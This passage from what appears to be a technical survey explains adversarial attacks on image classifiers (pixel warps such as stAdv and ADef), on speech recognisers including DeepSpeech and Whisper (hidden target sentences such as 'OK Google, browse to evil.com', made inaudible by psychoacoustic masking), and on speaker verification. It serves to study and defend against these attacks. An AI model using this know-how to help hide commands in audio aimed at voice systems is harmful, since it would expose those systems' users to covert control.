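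ADef looks for a small warp that changes the label, and it counts as successful only if no pixel moves by more than 3 pixels. Let g be a rival label's score minus the correct label's score, which is negative at the start, and let Dᵢ hold the slopes of g in pixel i's two displacements. Each step moves pixel i by

dᵢ = −g · Dᵢ / Σⱼ |Dⱼ|²

For example, suppose g is −2 and only two pixels matter, with slopes (1, 0) and (0, 3). The squares add up to 10, so the pixels move by (0.2, 0) and (0, 0.6). If the slopes stayed constant, g would rise by 0.2 × 1 + 0.6 × 3 = 2 and the labels would tie. In practice the slopes change, so ADef warps the image, recomputes the slopes and repeats. An average ImageNet photograph takes about four rounds. ADef uses a Gaussian filter instead of a smoothness penalty, blending each displacement with those around it.

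On ImageNet, ADef fooled the Inception-v3 network on 98.9% of correctly classified images and ResNet-101 on 99.8%. On average, the largest displacement in an image was only 0.6 pixels, but the largest change to any pixel value was about 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. That change is roughly 25 times a common limit for noise attacks on ImageNet, so a test that allows only small pixel changes would miss most of these images.

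Smoother warps are harder to find. On Inception-v3, the attack's success rate fell from 99.1% without the filter to 67.5% with the widest one. However, the 3-pixel limit may be too strict for very smooth warps, since people may not notice when a whole region shifts together.

Zhang and Wang (2019), in *Joint Adversarial Training*, set a much tighter limit of 0.3 pixels on CIFAR-10, about 1% of the image width. They adapted PGD to the flow field. Each step scales the gradient for a pixel's displacement to length 1 and moves the displacement by 0.15 in that direction. For example, a gradient of (3, 4) becomes (0.6, 0.8), so the first step is (0.09, 0.12). Three of these steps from zero would give a displacement of (0.27, 0.36). Its length of 0.45 exceeds the limit, so the projection shortens it to (0.18, 0.24), which has length 0.3. Twenty steps without a smoothness penalty cut a standard network's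 accuracy from 95.6% to 0.1%.

### Networks trained on pixel noise

A common defence is to train a network on adversarial examples. Xiao and colleagues attacked networks trained with pixel noise and found that stAdv succeeded far more often than pixel attacks. They concluded that warps are harder to defend against. But the pixel attacks had to stay within the noise limit used in training, while stAdv had no limit, which weakens the comparison. Later tests in the papers that introduced ADef, the 0.3-pixel attack and chroma-shift gave less clear-cut results. The table shows success rates against noise-trained networks.

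| Warping attack | Networks | Warp | Best pixel attack tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| stAdv, 2018 | 9 on MNIST | 28–50% | 1–9% |
| stAdv, 2018 | 6 on CIFAR-10 | 30–49% | 8–23% |
| ADef, up to 3 pixels | 2 on MNIST | 7% and 20% | 6% and 6% |
| Flow up to 0.3 pixels | 1 on CIFAR-10 | about 47% | about 48% |
| stAdv, repeated in 2021 | 3 ResNet-50s | 27–74% | 66–92% |

One of the networks attacked with ADef had the same design as one that Xiao and colleagues attacked with stAdv. When these networks were trained against PGD noise, the two attacks had similar success rates, 20% for ADef and 28% for stAdv. The 0.3-pixel warp did no better than noise, and stAdv did worse than noise in the 2021 tests. Pixel displacement and brightness changes can't be measured in the same unit, so none of these tests can establish which kind of attack is stronger in general. They do show that many networks trained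 on noise are still vulnerable to warps.

Combining warps with noise lowers accuracy more than either does alone. Zhang and Wang alternated gradient steps on the flow and the noise. Their noise-trained network had 85.7% accuracy on unaltered images, about 45% under either attack alone and 11.6% under both. If the two drops had simply added up, accuracy would have been about 5%. Engstrom and colleagues found a similar, nearly additive drop when they combined noise with rotation. However, training on warps alone raised accuracy under PGD noise from 0% to 18.7%, so the two weaknesses overlap somewhat.

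Blurring the input is a simpler defence. Xiao and colleagues replaced each pixel with the average of a 3-by-3 block before classification. This raised accuracy on stAdv images to 45–50% for CIFAR-10 and 59–80% for MNIST. But an attacker who knows about the blur can treat it as the network's first layer and compute gradients through it. When they did so, the attack's success rate returned to nearly 100%.

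### Why gradients work with thousands of displacements

On CIFAR-10, Engstrom and colleagues' gradient search over three parameters did no better than a single random transformation. Zhang and Wang's attack, which took 20 steps on 2,048 displacements, fooled a standard network almost every time. The networks differed, but that is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

Warping an image pixel by pixel can raise the loss more than shifting it, partly because a shift moves all pixels together and some of their effects on the loss cancel. Suppose that moving the reading points of four pixels to the right changes the loss at rates of +2, −3, +1 and −1 per pixel of movement. The rates sum to −1, so shifting all four points 0.3 pixels to the left raises the loss by 0.3 × 1 = 0.3. If each point can instead move 0.3 pixels in whichever direction raises the loss, the total rise is 0.3 × (2 + 3 + 1 + 1)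 = 2.1.

Because the attack can adjust thousands of displacements, tiny movements are enough to fool the network, and the gradient predicts the effect of tiny movements fairly well. A reading point that moves by 0.3 pixels still draws on the pixels right next to it, whereas a 30° rotation can move a reading point by 8 pixels or more in a 32-pixel image.

It is unclear how much of the gap this explains. Engstrom and colleagues blamed the low peaks in their loss plots and suspected that such peaks matter more when there are few parameters, but they did not test that suspicion. The two attacks differ in both how far pixels move and the number of parameters, so comparing them can't separate the two causes. Distance probably matters, because Kanbak and colleagues' gradient method found small rotations and shifts that fooled networks. Running one search with 3, 30 and 300 parameters, at the same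 maximum displacement, would help settle the question.

*SRAW-Attack* (Zhang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) falls between the two extremes. It warps radar images of vehicles by moving nine control points, which gives the attacker 18 parameters to adjust. A thin-plate spline, a formula based on how a thin metal sheet bends, sets the displacements between the points. The central point, where the vehicle is, is allowed to move less than the eight in the background. Zhang, Qin and colleagues expected gradients in so few dimensions to be noisy, so they averaged them over several warped copies and carried over part of each step's direction into the next. The attack succeeded on an average of 78.6% of images across eight networks, compared with 73.0% for PGD noise. Gradients can evidently work with 18 parameters, but the result doesn't show how much the averaging helped, because there was no comparison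 with plain gradient steps.

### One flow field for every image

All the attacks described so far compute a new warp for each image. A universal perturbation is one fixed change that fools a model on many different inputs, so the attacker can prepare it in advance. Zhang, Ruan and colleagues trained a generator network to produce one flow field and one noise pattern for all images in *Generalizing Universal Adversarial Attacks Beyond Additive Perturbations* (2020). They limited the typical difference between neighbouring displacements to a tenth of a pixel, because stronger warps visibly bent straight lines in some images.

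A fixed flow field produces a different perturbation on each image because it changes pixel values only where the image itself varies. In tests on CIFAR-10, loosening the limit on the flow raised the success rate. The table shows results for the VGG19 network on 50,000 ImageNet photographs that the generator had not seen in training.

| Universal perturbation | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Noise up to 0.04 | 94.8% |
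| Noise up to 0.03, plus flow | 97.0% |
| Noise up to 0.04, plus flow | 99.2% |

Adding the flow let the attacker use a quarter less noise and still fool the network more often. The benefit was less clear on a ResNet-101 trained on CIFAR-10, where adding the flow to noise of 0.04 raised the attack's success rate only from 88.6% to 89.6%.

### Warping attacks in 2025 and 2026

stAdv is still in use, both as a benchmark and as a component of larger attacks. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) includes it among a dozen attacks. A network trained on recoloured images classified 91.3% of unaltered images correctly but only 0.4% under stAdv, so training on one unusual kind of change gave almost no protection against another. *ARMOR* (2026) uses stAdv's flow field and smoothness penalty as one of several attacks on classifiers that tell real images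 from fake ones.

Warps can also help an attacker who adds pixel noise. Noise computed on a substitute model is more likely to fool other models if the attacker optimises it over many transformed copies of the image. *Perspective-Invariant Attack with Enhanced Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2026) found that simple changes of perspective work better for this than warps. Perspective changes, which keep straight lines straight, gave an average success rate of 80.7%, while thin-plate spline warps stayed below 75% at every strength tested. The proposed explanation is that bending distorts objects and makes the gradients unreliable. This is consistent with the results for stAdv, because here the attacker optimises the noise and uses warps only to vary the image.

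In *When Surfaces Lie*, Hu, Sun and colleagues (2026) imitate wrinkles in paper or cloth. They add up ripples of three sizes around randomly placed centres to form a height map, move each pixel in proportion to the local slope and adjust the brightness to match. The attacker controls only a few numbers, such as the strength and frequency of the ripples, and searches for them with a genetic algorithm, which tries a population of settings, keeps the best, recombines and randomly alters them, and repeats. Once a setting fools the model, the algorithm selects for versions that look more like the original, as measured by SSIM and LPIPS.

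The wrinkle attack is black-box and needs only the model's scores. Hu and colleagues ran it on 300 photographs and reported that it lowered the accuracy of four classifiers based on CLIP. They argue that the random centres and the uneven loss would make gradient search unstable, but they didn't test this because they ruled out gradient access from the start. They also used GPT-4o to score how natural the images looked, which is weaker evidence than the human judgements collected for stAdv and chroma-shift.

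## Attacks that make a speech recogniser write a chosen sentence

An image classifier picks a label from a fixed list, but a speech recogniser writes a whole sentence, and there are far too many possible sentences to score one by one. Attackers usually aim at a particular sentence, because an untargeted attack can succeed just by causing a spelling mistake. In 2017, an attack called Houdini could only target phrases that sounded like the original. In *Audio Adversarial Examples* (2018), Carlini and Wagner adapted their attack on image classifiers to speech and made a recogniser write any sentence they chose.

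### From a recording to text

They attacked Mozilla's open-source version of DeepSpeech, a recogniser that Hannun, Case and colleagues introduced in *Deep Speech* (2014). It takes recordings with 16,000 samples a second. Each sample is a whole number between −32,768 and 32,767 that gives the height of the sound wave at that instant. A five-second clip has 80,000 of these numbers, and an attacker can change all of them.

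DeepSpeech divides the recording into 50 frames a second, one every 320 samples. A spectral transform, the mel-frequency cepstrum, turns each frame into a short list of numbers that describe how its energy is spread across frequencies. A recurrent neural network, which carries information from one frame to the next, then computes a probability for each character in each frame. The 28 characters are the 26 letters, the space and a "blank", written ε, which stands for no character.

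A half-second recording of "hello" has 25 frames, but the word has only five letters. DeepSpeech turns frames into text by merging neighbouring repeats and then deleting the blanks, written ε, so "aabεεb" becomes "abb". A double letter survives only if a blank separates the two letters, and without one "hello" would come out as "helo".

### CTC loss

The transcripts used for training don't show which letter belongs to which frame. Connectionist temporal classification (CTC) gets round this by counting every possibility. A sequence with one character per frame is an alignment of whatever phrase it reduces to. The probability of an alignment is the product of its characters' probabilities, and the probability of a phrase is the sum over all its alignments. The CTC loss is minus the logarithm of that sum:

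CTC-Loss(x, t) = −log Σ_π Πᵢ yᵢ(πᵢ)

Here t is the phrase, π runs over its alignments, and yᵢ(πᵢ) is the probability the model assigns to the alignment's i-th character in frame i.

Take a recording of three frames and the phrase "ab". Suppose the probabilities of "a", "b" and the blank are 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3 in the first frame, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 in the second, and 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2 in the third. Five alignments reduce to "ab":

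| Alignment | Probability |
|---|---|
| a a b | 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.126 |
| a b b | 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.168 |
| a b ε | 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.048 |
| a ε b | 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.126 |
| ε a b | 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.063 |

They add up to 0.531, so the loss is 0.63.

Real recordings have too many alignments to list. A 50-character phrase with no double letters has about 2 × 10⁴⁰ alignments in 100 frames, according to a formula in Hannun's *Sequence Modeling With CTC* (2017). The sum is still quick to compute because the algorithm merges partial alignments that have produced the same output by the same frame.

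The loss also has a slope with respect to every probability, which an attacker needs. In the example, four of the five alignments have "b" in the third frame, and raising the probability of "b" in that frame lowers the loss at a rate of 0.69 / 0.531 = 1.30.

To write a transcript, the recogniser searches for the most probable phrase, which it can find only approximately. Greedy decoding takes the most probable character in each frame and reduces the result. Beam search follows many candidates and adds up the probabilities of alignments that lead to the same text. The two methods can disagree. Suppose a recording has two frames, each with probability 0.6 for the blank (ε) and 0.4 for "a". Greedy decoding picks two blanks and writes nothing. But three alignments (aa, aε and εa) reduce to "a", and their probabilities add up to 0.64, so beam search writes "a". Beam search can also use a language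 model, which scores how plausible the words are. In an example from Hannun and colleagues, this corrects "bostin" to "boston".

### How Carlini and Wagner's attack works

The attacker adds a perturbation δ to the recording x, with one adjustable number per sample. The gradient has to pass through the spectral transform to reach the samples. The earlier Houdini attack could not do this, so it produced adversarial spectrograms but not adversarial recordings, according to *Targeted Adversarial Examples for Black Box Audio Systems* (Taori, Kamsetty and colleagues, 2018). Carlini and Wagner extended the gradient computation through the transform, so one backward pass runs from the CTC loss through the network to all the raw samples.

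They measured the loudness of the perturbation relative to the recording in decibels (dB):

dB_x(δ) = 20 · log₁₀(max |δᵢ| / max |xᵢ|)

This is the L-infinity norm of the perturbation as a share of the recording's peak, on a logarithmic scale. At −20 dB, the largest change is a tenth of the peak, and each further drop of 20 dB divides it by ten.

The attacker then solves

minimise ‖δ‖² + c · CTC-Loss(x + δ, t), with dB_x(δ) ≤ τ

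where t is now the target sentence, ‖δ‖ is the L2 norm, c sets the balance between the two terms, and τ is a cap on loudness. The cap starts high. Once the search finds a perturbation that produces the target sentence, the attacker lowers the cap and continues from there, until the search finds no more solutions. Each search takes at most 5,000 gradient steps.

A search that minimises the decibel figure directly tends to swing back and forth around a solution without settling. The figure depends only on the largest change to any sample, so its gradient reduces only that change. The L2 term reduces all the changes together, while the cap limits the largest one.

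Carlini and Wagner took 100 recordings from Common Voice, a public collection of read sentences, and chose ten wrong target sentences for each. All 1,000 attacks produced a transcript that matched the target exactly. The mean distortion was −31 dB, which means the largest change to any sample was typically about 2.8% of the recording's peak. In 95% of cases, the distortion was between −15 dB (18% of the peak) and −45 dB (0.6%). Longer targets needed more distortion, about 0.1 dB for each extra character. Generating one adversarial example took about an hour on a single graphics processor, or a few minutes per example when the processor worked on ten at once.

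Carlini and Wagner compared −31 dB, which is quiet but not inaudible, to the difference in loudness between the background noise in a quiet room and a person talking. Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, used the same method on another recogniser. When asked whether they heard any noise, listeners reported some in 66% of the adversarial examples, compared with 19% of the unaltered recordings. The next section describes how later attacks kept the perturbation below the masking threshold, the level below which the speech makes it inaudible.

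The attack needs many steps. A single step of FGSM, which is often enough to fool an image classifier, could cause untargeted errors but didn't produce a target sentence. Carlini and Wagner plotted the loss for one recording along the FGSM direction and along the straight line to a known adversarial example. The loss fell faster at first along the FGSM direction but soon levelled off, while it kept falling along the other line. They attributed this to the spectral transform and the many rounds of the recurrent network, which make the output far from linear in the audio samples.

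### Leaving correct characters alone

CTC loss works well for training, but it makes an attacker's search waste part of the perturbation on characters that are already right. Suppose the target is "ABCD" and the transcript reads "ABCX", so only the last character needs to change. Raising the probability of "A" in its frame from 0.6 to 0.9 still lowers the CTC loss for that alignment by 0.41.

Carlini and Wagner therefore added a second stage. They take the adversarial example from the first stage, read off the most probable character in each frame, and fix that sequence as the alignment to aim for. Each frame now has its own target character, just as an image has a target label, so they can use a hinge loss like the margin loss in their image attack:

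ℓ = max(M − yₜ, 0)

Here yₜ is the score of the frame's target character and M is the highest score among the other characters. The paper's printed formula subtracts in the opposite order, which would penalise frames that are already right. The version here matches the paper's explanation.

If "X" scores 0.7 in the last frame and "D" scores 0.2, that frame's loss is the difference, 0.5. In the first frame, "A" already scores highest, so the loss is zero and raising the score of "A" would not lower it. The size penalty can then shrink the perturbation there until "A" only just scores highest.

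Each frame also gets its own constant cᵢ instead of sharing a single c. Some characters are harder to produce than others, and a shared constant has to be large enough for the hardest one, so it is larger than necessary for the others.

The second stage lowered the mean distortion from −31 dB to −38 dB, or from 2.8% of the peak to 1.3%. However, the attack now controls only one alignment, so it was guaranteed to succeed only against greedy decoding, which uses a single alignment. Beam search adds up the probabilities of many alignments, so another phrase can score higher even when the target character is the most probable in every frame, as in the two-frame example above. Under beam search, the transcripts were often closer to the target than to the original sentence but did not match the target exactly.

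### Fast text, music and silence

DeepSpeech can write at most one character per frame, or 50 a second, which is far faster than anyone speaks. Carlini and Wagner made it write target text at this rate. This leaves no room for blanks or repeats, so only one alignment is possible, and they could use the hinge loss without a first stage to find the alignment.

They also attacked recordings without speech, making DeepSpeech transcribe five-second clips of classical music as sentences from Common Voice. This took 20,000 gradient steps instead of 5,000. They could also make DeepSpeech write nothing when someone was speaking. They counted any mixture of blanks and spaces as silence, so the search only had to make either a blank or a space the most likely output in each frame.

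| Experiment | Mean distortion | Share of peak |
|---|---|---|
| Speech to a chosen sentence, CTC loss | −31 dB | 2.8% |
| The same with the hinge loss, greedy decoding | −38 dB | 1.3% |
| Text at 50 characters a second | −18 dB | 12.6% |
| Music to a chosen sentence | −20 dB | 10% |
| Speech to silence | below −45 dB | under 0.6% |

Silence is by far the easiest target. Carlini and Wagner think this partly explains why longer recordings seemed easier to attack. The attacker can silence the unwanted sounds in a long recording and keep a sequence that nearly matches the target, but in a short one has to create characters that weren't there.

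The quietest examples were also fragile. Random noise too weak to change the transcript of an ordinary recording could remove the target sentence. Carlini and Wagner could make examples that withstood noise at −30 dB, but the perturbation had to be about 10 dB louder, or three times the amplitude. To withstand MP3 compression, it had to be about 15 dB louder. They computed the gradient as if compression left the recording unchanged. This gradient was wrong at any single step but worked on average over many. None of their examples still worked after being played through a loudspeaker and recorded again.

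### Recognisers that write one token at a time

CTC is still in use in newer recognisers such as wav2vec 2.0, but others, including OpenAI's Whisper, are sequence-to-sequence models. An encoder turns the recording into a series of vectors, and a decoder writes the transcript one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. The choice of each token depends on the recording and on the tokens written so far. There are no blanks and no alignments to sum over, so ordinary cross-entropy takes the place of CTC loss:

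L = −Σᵢ log P(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁, x + δ)

Suppose the target is "call home". If the model gives "call" a probability of 0.1 as the first token, and "home" a probability of 0.5 after "call", the loss is 2.30 + 0.69, or about 3.0. The rest of the attack stays the same, with gradient steps on the audio samples and a cap on the change that tightens after each success. Qin and colleagues ran the attack on 100 recordings against Lingvo, a sequence-to-sequence recogniser from Google, using targets about as long as the original sentences. Lingvo produced the exact target every time.

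Olivier and Raj (2022), in *There is more than one kind of robustness*, found that Whisper was harder to attack with the standard method because the first token was especially hard to change. One likely reason is that Whisper predicts each later token from both the audio and the target's earlier words, but has only the audio for the first. They doubled the first token's weight in the loss and used "OK Google, browse to evil.com" as the target sentence.

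With this change, the attack produced the exact sentence in 76% to 100% of cases on the English-only Whisper models and in 53% to 82% on the multilingual ones. Each figure comes from only 17 recordings, so one recording shifts it by about 6 percentage points. The attack succeeded in 82% of cases on both the smallest and the largest multilingual models, so success did not fall steadily with model size.

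The largest model needed a louder perturbation than the smallest. Olivier and Raj measured loudness by the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), which compares the energy of the whole recording with that of the whole perturbation, so a higher figure means a quieter attack. The average was 36.6 dB for the smallest multilingual model and 26.6 dB for the largest, a difference of about three times in amplitude. These figures aren't comparable with Carlini and Wagner's, which compare only the peaks. Olivier and Raj also say they counted an attack as successful only if its SNR stayed above 30 dB. The averages for the two largest models are inconsistent with that rule, so the success rates for those models may include perturbations that were too loud.

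### Black-box attacks

Taori and colleagues attacked DeepSpeech without its gradient, using a genetic algorithm like the one in the wrinkle attack on images. The algorithm ranks altered copies of the recording by their CTC loss for the target phrase, combines pairs of good copies by taking about half the samples from each, and adds random noise to some samples. The noise is above about 7,000 hertz, where human hearing is less sensitive. When progress stalls, the algorithm adds noise more often, which helps it escape dead ends.

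Random changes become inefficient once the transcript is within two letters of the target, because only a few samples still need to change. The attack then estimates the gradient instead, by changing one sample slightly, querying the model and dividing the change in loss by the change in the sample. A full estimate for a five-second clip would take 80,000 queries, one for each sample, whereas a white-box attacker gets the full gradient from one backward pass. To limit the queries, the attack tests only 100 random samples in each round.

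After 3,000 rounds, the attack produced the exact target in 35 of 100 recordings, although the targets were only two common words long. Most failures were near misses, and the average over all recordings was 2.3 wrong letters. Taori and colleagues also report that transcripts were 89% similar to the target, but this overstates the similarity because they divided the number of wrong letters by the length of the original transcript instead of the length of the short target. The attack also needs the model's probabilities for every frame, which a service that returns only text doesn't provide.

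The attack in *Generative Testing of Automated Speech Recognition Systems* (2026) searches over the output of a text-to-speech system and uses only Whisper's final transcripts. It is untargeted, meaning it doesn't try to produce a chosen sentence, and it synthesises new speech instead of altering a recording.

The other black-box route is to compute the perturbation on a substitute model and hope that it transfers. This has worked less well for target sentences than for image labels. *Boosting the Transferability of Audio Adversarial Examples with Acoustic Representation Optimization* (2025) adds a second loss term to improve transfer. The term makes the altered recording resemble a real recording of the target sentence in the features that a separate speech network computes. *Selective Masking Adversarial Attack on Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2025) sets an easier task, in which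 two sound sources overlap and the attacker makes the recogniser ignore one and transcribe the other. Examples computed on a CTC model transferred to Whisper in 52% of cases and to Microsoft's Azure service in 48%. The chosen words were already audible in these recordings, so the result doesn't show that an arbitrary sentence would transfer as often.

Untargeted attacks transfer better, though not between all models. Researchers usually measure them by the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. Xie, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Hearing the Unspoken*, trained a generator to disturb wav2vec 2.0, and its perturbations raised that model's error rate from 2% to as much as 36%. The same perturbations raised the error rate of HuBERT, another CTC model, to 19%. They had almost no effect on a small Whisper model, whose error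 rate stayed within about 1.5 percentage points of its usual 4%.

Xie and colleagues suggest several reasons but did not test them separately. Whisper's decoder can use the surrounding words to infer the words in a damaged stretch of sound. Its training on 680,000 hours of labelled audio may also have made it less sensitive to local distortions than the two CTC models, which first learned from audio without transcripts. Finally, Whisper starts from a spectrogram, while the CTC models take raw samples as input.

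Transfer is much stronger when the two models are related. Many organisations take a public recogniser, train it further on their own data and keep the result private. In *TransferBreaker*, Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues (2026) computed perturbations on public models, including two versions of Whisper, and applied them to privately fine-tuned versions of those models for Polish, Portuguese and Arabic. The attack raised the average word error rate from 16.4% to 92.6% without querying the private models. Keeping the parameters secret therefore offers little protection against disruption if the original model is public. These attacks accepted any wrong output, so they don't show whether chosen sentences would transfer as well.

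### Attacks on speaker recognition

A speaker recognition system identifies who is talking, not what they say. A network turns each recording into a list of numbers called an embedding, which should be similar for recordings of the same voice. To verify a claimed identity, the system compares the new recording's embedding with a stored one and accepts the speaker if the two are similar enough.

Attacking a speaker recogniser is simpler than attacking a speech recogniser, because the output is a single decision and there is no text to align with the audio. Wang, Guo and Xie (2020), in *Inaudible Adversarial Perturbations for Targeted Attack in Speaker Recognition*, minimised the cross-entropy for a chosen speaker. With a cap on the change to each sample, they succeeded in 71% to 74% of cases. When they replaced the cap with a penalty based on the masking threshold, the success rate rose to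 between 94% and 98.5%, probably because the perturbation could then carry more energy. When they started from music instead of speech, they still succeeded in 91.5% of cases.

A single gradient step can also be enough for an untargeted attack. *An Effective Energy Mask-based Adversarial Evasion Attacks against Misclassification in Speaker Recognition* (2026) reports that FGSM raised one network's equal error rate from 0.25% to 41.7%, while PGD raised it to only slightly more, 43.5%. The equal error rate is the error rate at the setting where a system rejects genuine speakers as often as it accepts impostors, and guessing would give 50%.

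An attack that changes the transcript can also make the speaker harder to recognise. Dar, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Phonetics on Speaker Identity in Adversarial Voice Attack*, repeated Carlini and Wagner's attack on DeepSpeech with recordings of 109 speakers and 16 target phrases. They checked whether two verification networks still recognised the speakers, at a setting that accepts one impostor in a thousand. Both networks recognised every speaker when the target was "yes" or "open the door". For one very long sentence, one network recognised 44% of the speakers and the other 72%. Longer targets generally needed louder perturbations, so length alone may not be the cause.

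The results for another long sentence cover only 47 of the 109 speakers. DeepSpeech's speed limit may partly explain why the others are missing. The sentence has 123 characters, including spaces, and two double letters that each need a blank in between, so no recording shorter than 2.5 seconds could produce it.

Black-box attackers can exploit the similarity score that many verification systems return. FakeBob used the scores of slightly altered recordings to estimate a gradient, which took at least 10,000 queries. In the later paper *Scores Know Bob's Voice*, Hwang, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue against searching over raw audio samples, because there are so many of them and most changes to them have little to do with the speaker's identity. They trained a network that turns embeddings back into speech and searched over embeddings instead. Their best version impersonated up to 91.65% of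 victims with 50 queries each and needed no recording of the victim's voice.

As with rotations, searching over fewer numbers makes attacks without gradients practical. But FakeBob also had to keep its result close to an existing recording, which partly explains why it took more work. Hwang and colleagues generate entirely new speech, so theirs is an impersonation and not, strictly speaking, an adversarial example.

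## Making audio attacks inaudible and able to survive a room

Most listeners could hear the perturbations that Carlini and Wagner added to speech, and none of their examples still worked after playback through a loudspeaker. Later attackers hid the perturbation under the speech, and they computed it for hundreds of simulated rooms so that it would survive playback. Each method works fairly well alone, but combining them has been much harder.

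### How one sound hides another

A loud sound makes quieter sounds at nearby frequencies inaudible, an effect called frequency masking. MP3 compression uses this effect to discard parts of a recording that nobody would hear. The masking threshold is the loudness below which an added sound is inaudible at a given frequency and moment.

Qin and colleagues computed the threshold from the original recording. They cut the recording into overlapping windows of 2,048 samples (128 milliseconds), starting every 32 milliseconds so that the threshold could follow the speech. They then used a Fourier transform to calculate the loudness of each frequency in a window, on a scale that set the loudest one to 96 dB.

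The next step is to find the maskers, the peaks that hide other sounds. A masker has to be louder than its immediate neighbours, loud enough to hear in silence, and the loudest sound within half a Bark. The Bark scale divides the range of hearing into 24 bands that match how the ear separates frequencies. One Bark is about 160 hertz wide near 1,000 hertz and much wider at high frequencies.

Each masker has its own threshold, which is highest at the masker's frequency and falls off on both sides. According to the formulas Qin and colleagues used, a peak of 80 dB at 1,000 hertz hides sounds of up to about 72 dB at the same frequency. One Bark higher, at 1,166 hertz, it hides sounds of up to 59 dB, but one Bark lower, at 850 hertz, only up to 45 dB. Without the peak, people could hear a sound as quiet as about 3 dB at 1,000 hertz.

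The overall threshold is the sum of the power each masker can hide and the power that is inaudible even in silence. If two maskers can each hide 50 dB at some frequency, together they can hide 53 dB, because doubling the power adds 3 dB.

### Replacing the loudness cap with a masking penalty

Carlini and Wagner's cap on loudness treats a loud vowel and a silent pause alike, although the vowel could hide a much larger change. Qin and colleagues instead minimised

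L(x + δ, t) + α · M(δ), with M(δ) = average over k of max(p(k) − θ(k), 0)

L is the recogniser's loss for the target sentence t, p(k) is the loudness of the perturbation in frequency bin k, θ(k) is the masking threshold in that bin, and α is the weight of the penalty. Only the part of the perturbation above the threshold adds to the penalty.

Suppose a window has three bins:

| Bin | Threshold | Perturbation | Excess |
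|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 dB | 50 dB | 0 dB |
| 2 | 45 dB | 52 dB | 7 dB |
| 3 | 30 dB | 31 dB | 1 dB |

The penalty is (0 + 7 + 1)/3, or 2.67, and with α = 0.05 it adds 0.13 to the objective. The attacker can make the perturbation 10 dB louder in bin 1 without adding to the penalty, while the penalty pushes it down in the other two bins. In practice, the logarithm in the decibel scale made the gradients unstable, so Qin and colleagues computed the excess in units of power. The excess in bin 2 is seven times that in bin 3 in decibels but about 490 times in power, so the penalty acts mostly on the loudest violations.

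Minimising this objective from the start proved difficult, because it is hard to push a large perturbation below the threshold while still fooling the recogniser. The attack therefore has two stages. The first takes 1,000 steps and follows Carlini and Wagner's method, with a shrinking loudness cap and no masking penalty. It produces a small perturbation that fools the recogniser.

The next 4,000 steps remove the cap and add the penalty, with α starting at 0.05. Every 20 steps, α rises by a fifth if the recogniser outputs the target sentence, and every 50 steps it falls by a fifth if the recogniser doesn't. The search therefore keeps making the perturbation harder to hear while the attack works, and loosens this requirement when it fails. The recogniser Lingvo output the exact target for all 1,000 recordings.

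Qin and colleagues recruited 80 listeners online to find out what people heard, and excluded three who failed control questions. Each listener wore headphones, answered one of three questions about 20 sets of clips and could replay the clips as often as they liked.

| Question | Unaltered speech | Carlini and Wagner's attack | Masked attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does this clip contain any noise? (yes) | 19% | 66% | 23% |
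| Are these two clips identical? (yes, compared with the original) | 85% | 24% | 76% |
| Which clip sounds more natural? (chose the original) | 50% if guessing | 82% | 66% |

The difference between 19% and 23% was not statistically significant, so someone who hears only the altered clip would probably not notice the alteration. When listeners could compare the clip with the original, they did better than chance. They also got slightly better at spotting altered clips in the second half of the test.

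A masked perturbation can be harder to hear even though it carries more energy. Szurley and Kolter (2019), in *Perceptual Based Adversarial Audio Attacks*, attacked 100 recordings with and without a masking penalty and reached the target every time. The penalty lowered the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) from 27.9 to 24.1 dB, so the perturbation had more than twice the energy. Yet the score from a standard speech-quality formula rose from 3.3 to 4.0 on a scale of 0.5 to 4.5. Such a score is weaker evidence than listeners' judgments, but the result shows why SNR alone is a poor measure of what people hear.

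### Masking against a hybrid recogniser

In *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding*, Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues (2018) had already used masking against Kaldi, an open-source recogniser with a different, hybrid design. In Kaldi, a neural network estimates which speech sound each short frame of audio contains, and a separate search through a graph of sounds, words and grammar finds the most likely sentence.

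To attack the network, the attacker needs a target sound for every frame. Schönherr and colleagues used an algorithm called forced alignment to find the timing at which the target sentence best fits the recording. They measured success by the word error rate against the target sentence, so a lower rate means a more successful attack. In one test, the rate was 36% with forced alignment, compared with 64% when they spread the target's sounds evenly over the recording.

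They also applied the threshold through the gradient instead of adding a penalty to the loss. They multiplied the gradient at each frequency by a factor that falls to zero as the perturbation rises to the threshold. A tolerance lets the perturbation somewhat exceed the threshold before the factor reaches zero. The table shows results for speech after 500 steps.

| Tolerance above the threshold | Word errors against the target | Average excess above the threshold |
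|---|---|---|
| No threshold | 2% | 10.1 dB |
| 40 dB | 11% | 6.5 dB |
| 20 dB | 36% | 5.5 dB |
| 0 dB | 138% | 3.1 dB |

The rate can exceed 100% because the recogniser may write extra words. Even with no tolerance, some excess remained, partly because changing one frequency also affects its neighbours. Running the attack for more steps helped. With up to 5,000 steps on 100 random pairs of speech recordings and targets, it failed twice at a tolerance of 40 dB. The worst result in that test was nine failures, on music with no tolerance.

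In a soundproof room, 22 listeners transcribed original and altered recordings. Their error rates were 12.59% for the originals and 12.61% for the altered versions, and nobody wrote down the hidden sentence. In a separate test, 27 listeners compared the sound quality of altered recordings with the original. They rated the masked versions above the unmasked ones but usually below the original, so they could hear a difference. This matches what Qin and colleagues found when listeners could compare two clips, but listeners in the two studies answered different questions, so the results can't show which attack is quieter.

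Hiding a perturbation below the threshold also makes it vulnerable to anything that removes inaudible sound. When Schönherr and colleagues compressed their examples as MP3 files, Kaldi no longer transcribed the target correctly, though it didn't recover the original sentence either. Dompteur, a later defence, uses masking thresholds to filter out inaudible sounds before recognition.

### Why a working file fails when played aloud

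All the attacks so far feed a sound file directly to the recogniser. Playing that file in a room changes the sound. The loudspeaker and microphone weaken some frequencies, background noise mixes with the recording, and the microphone picks up echoes from walls and furniture as well as the direct sound.

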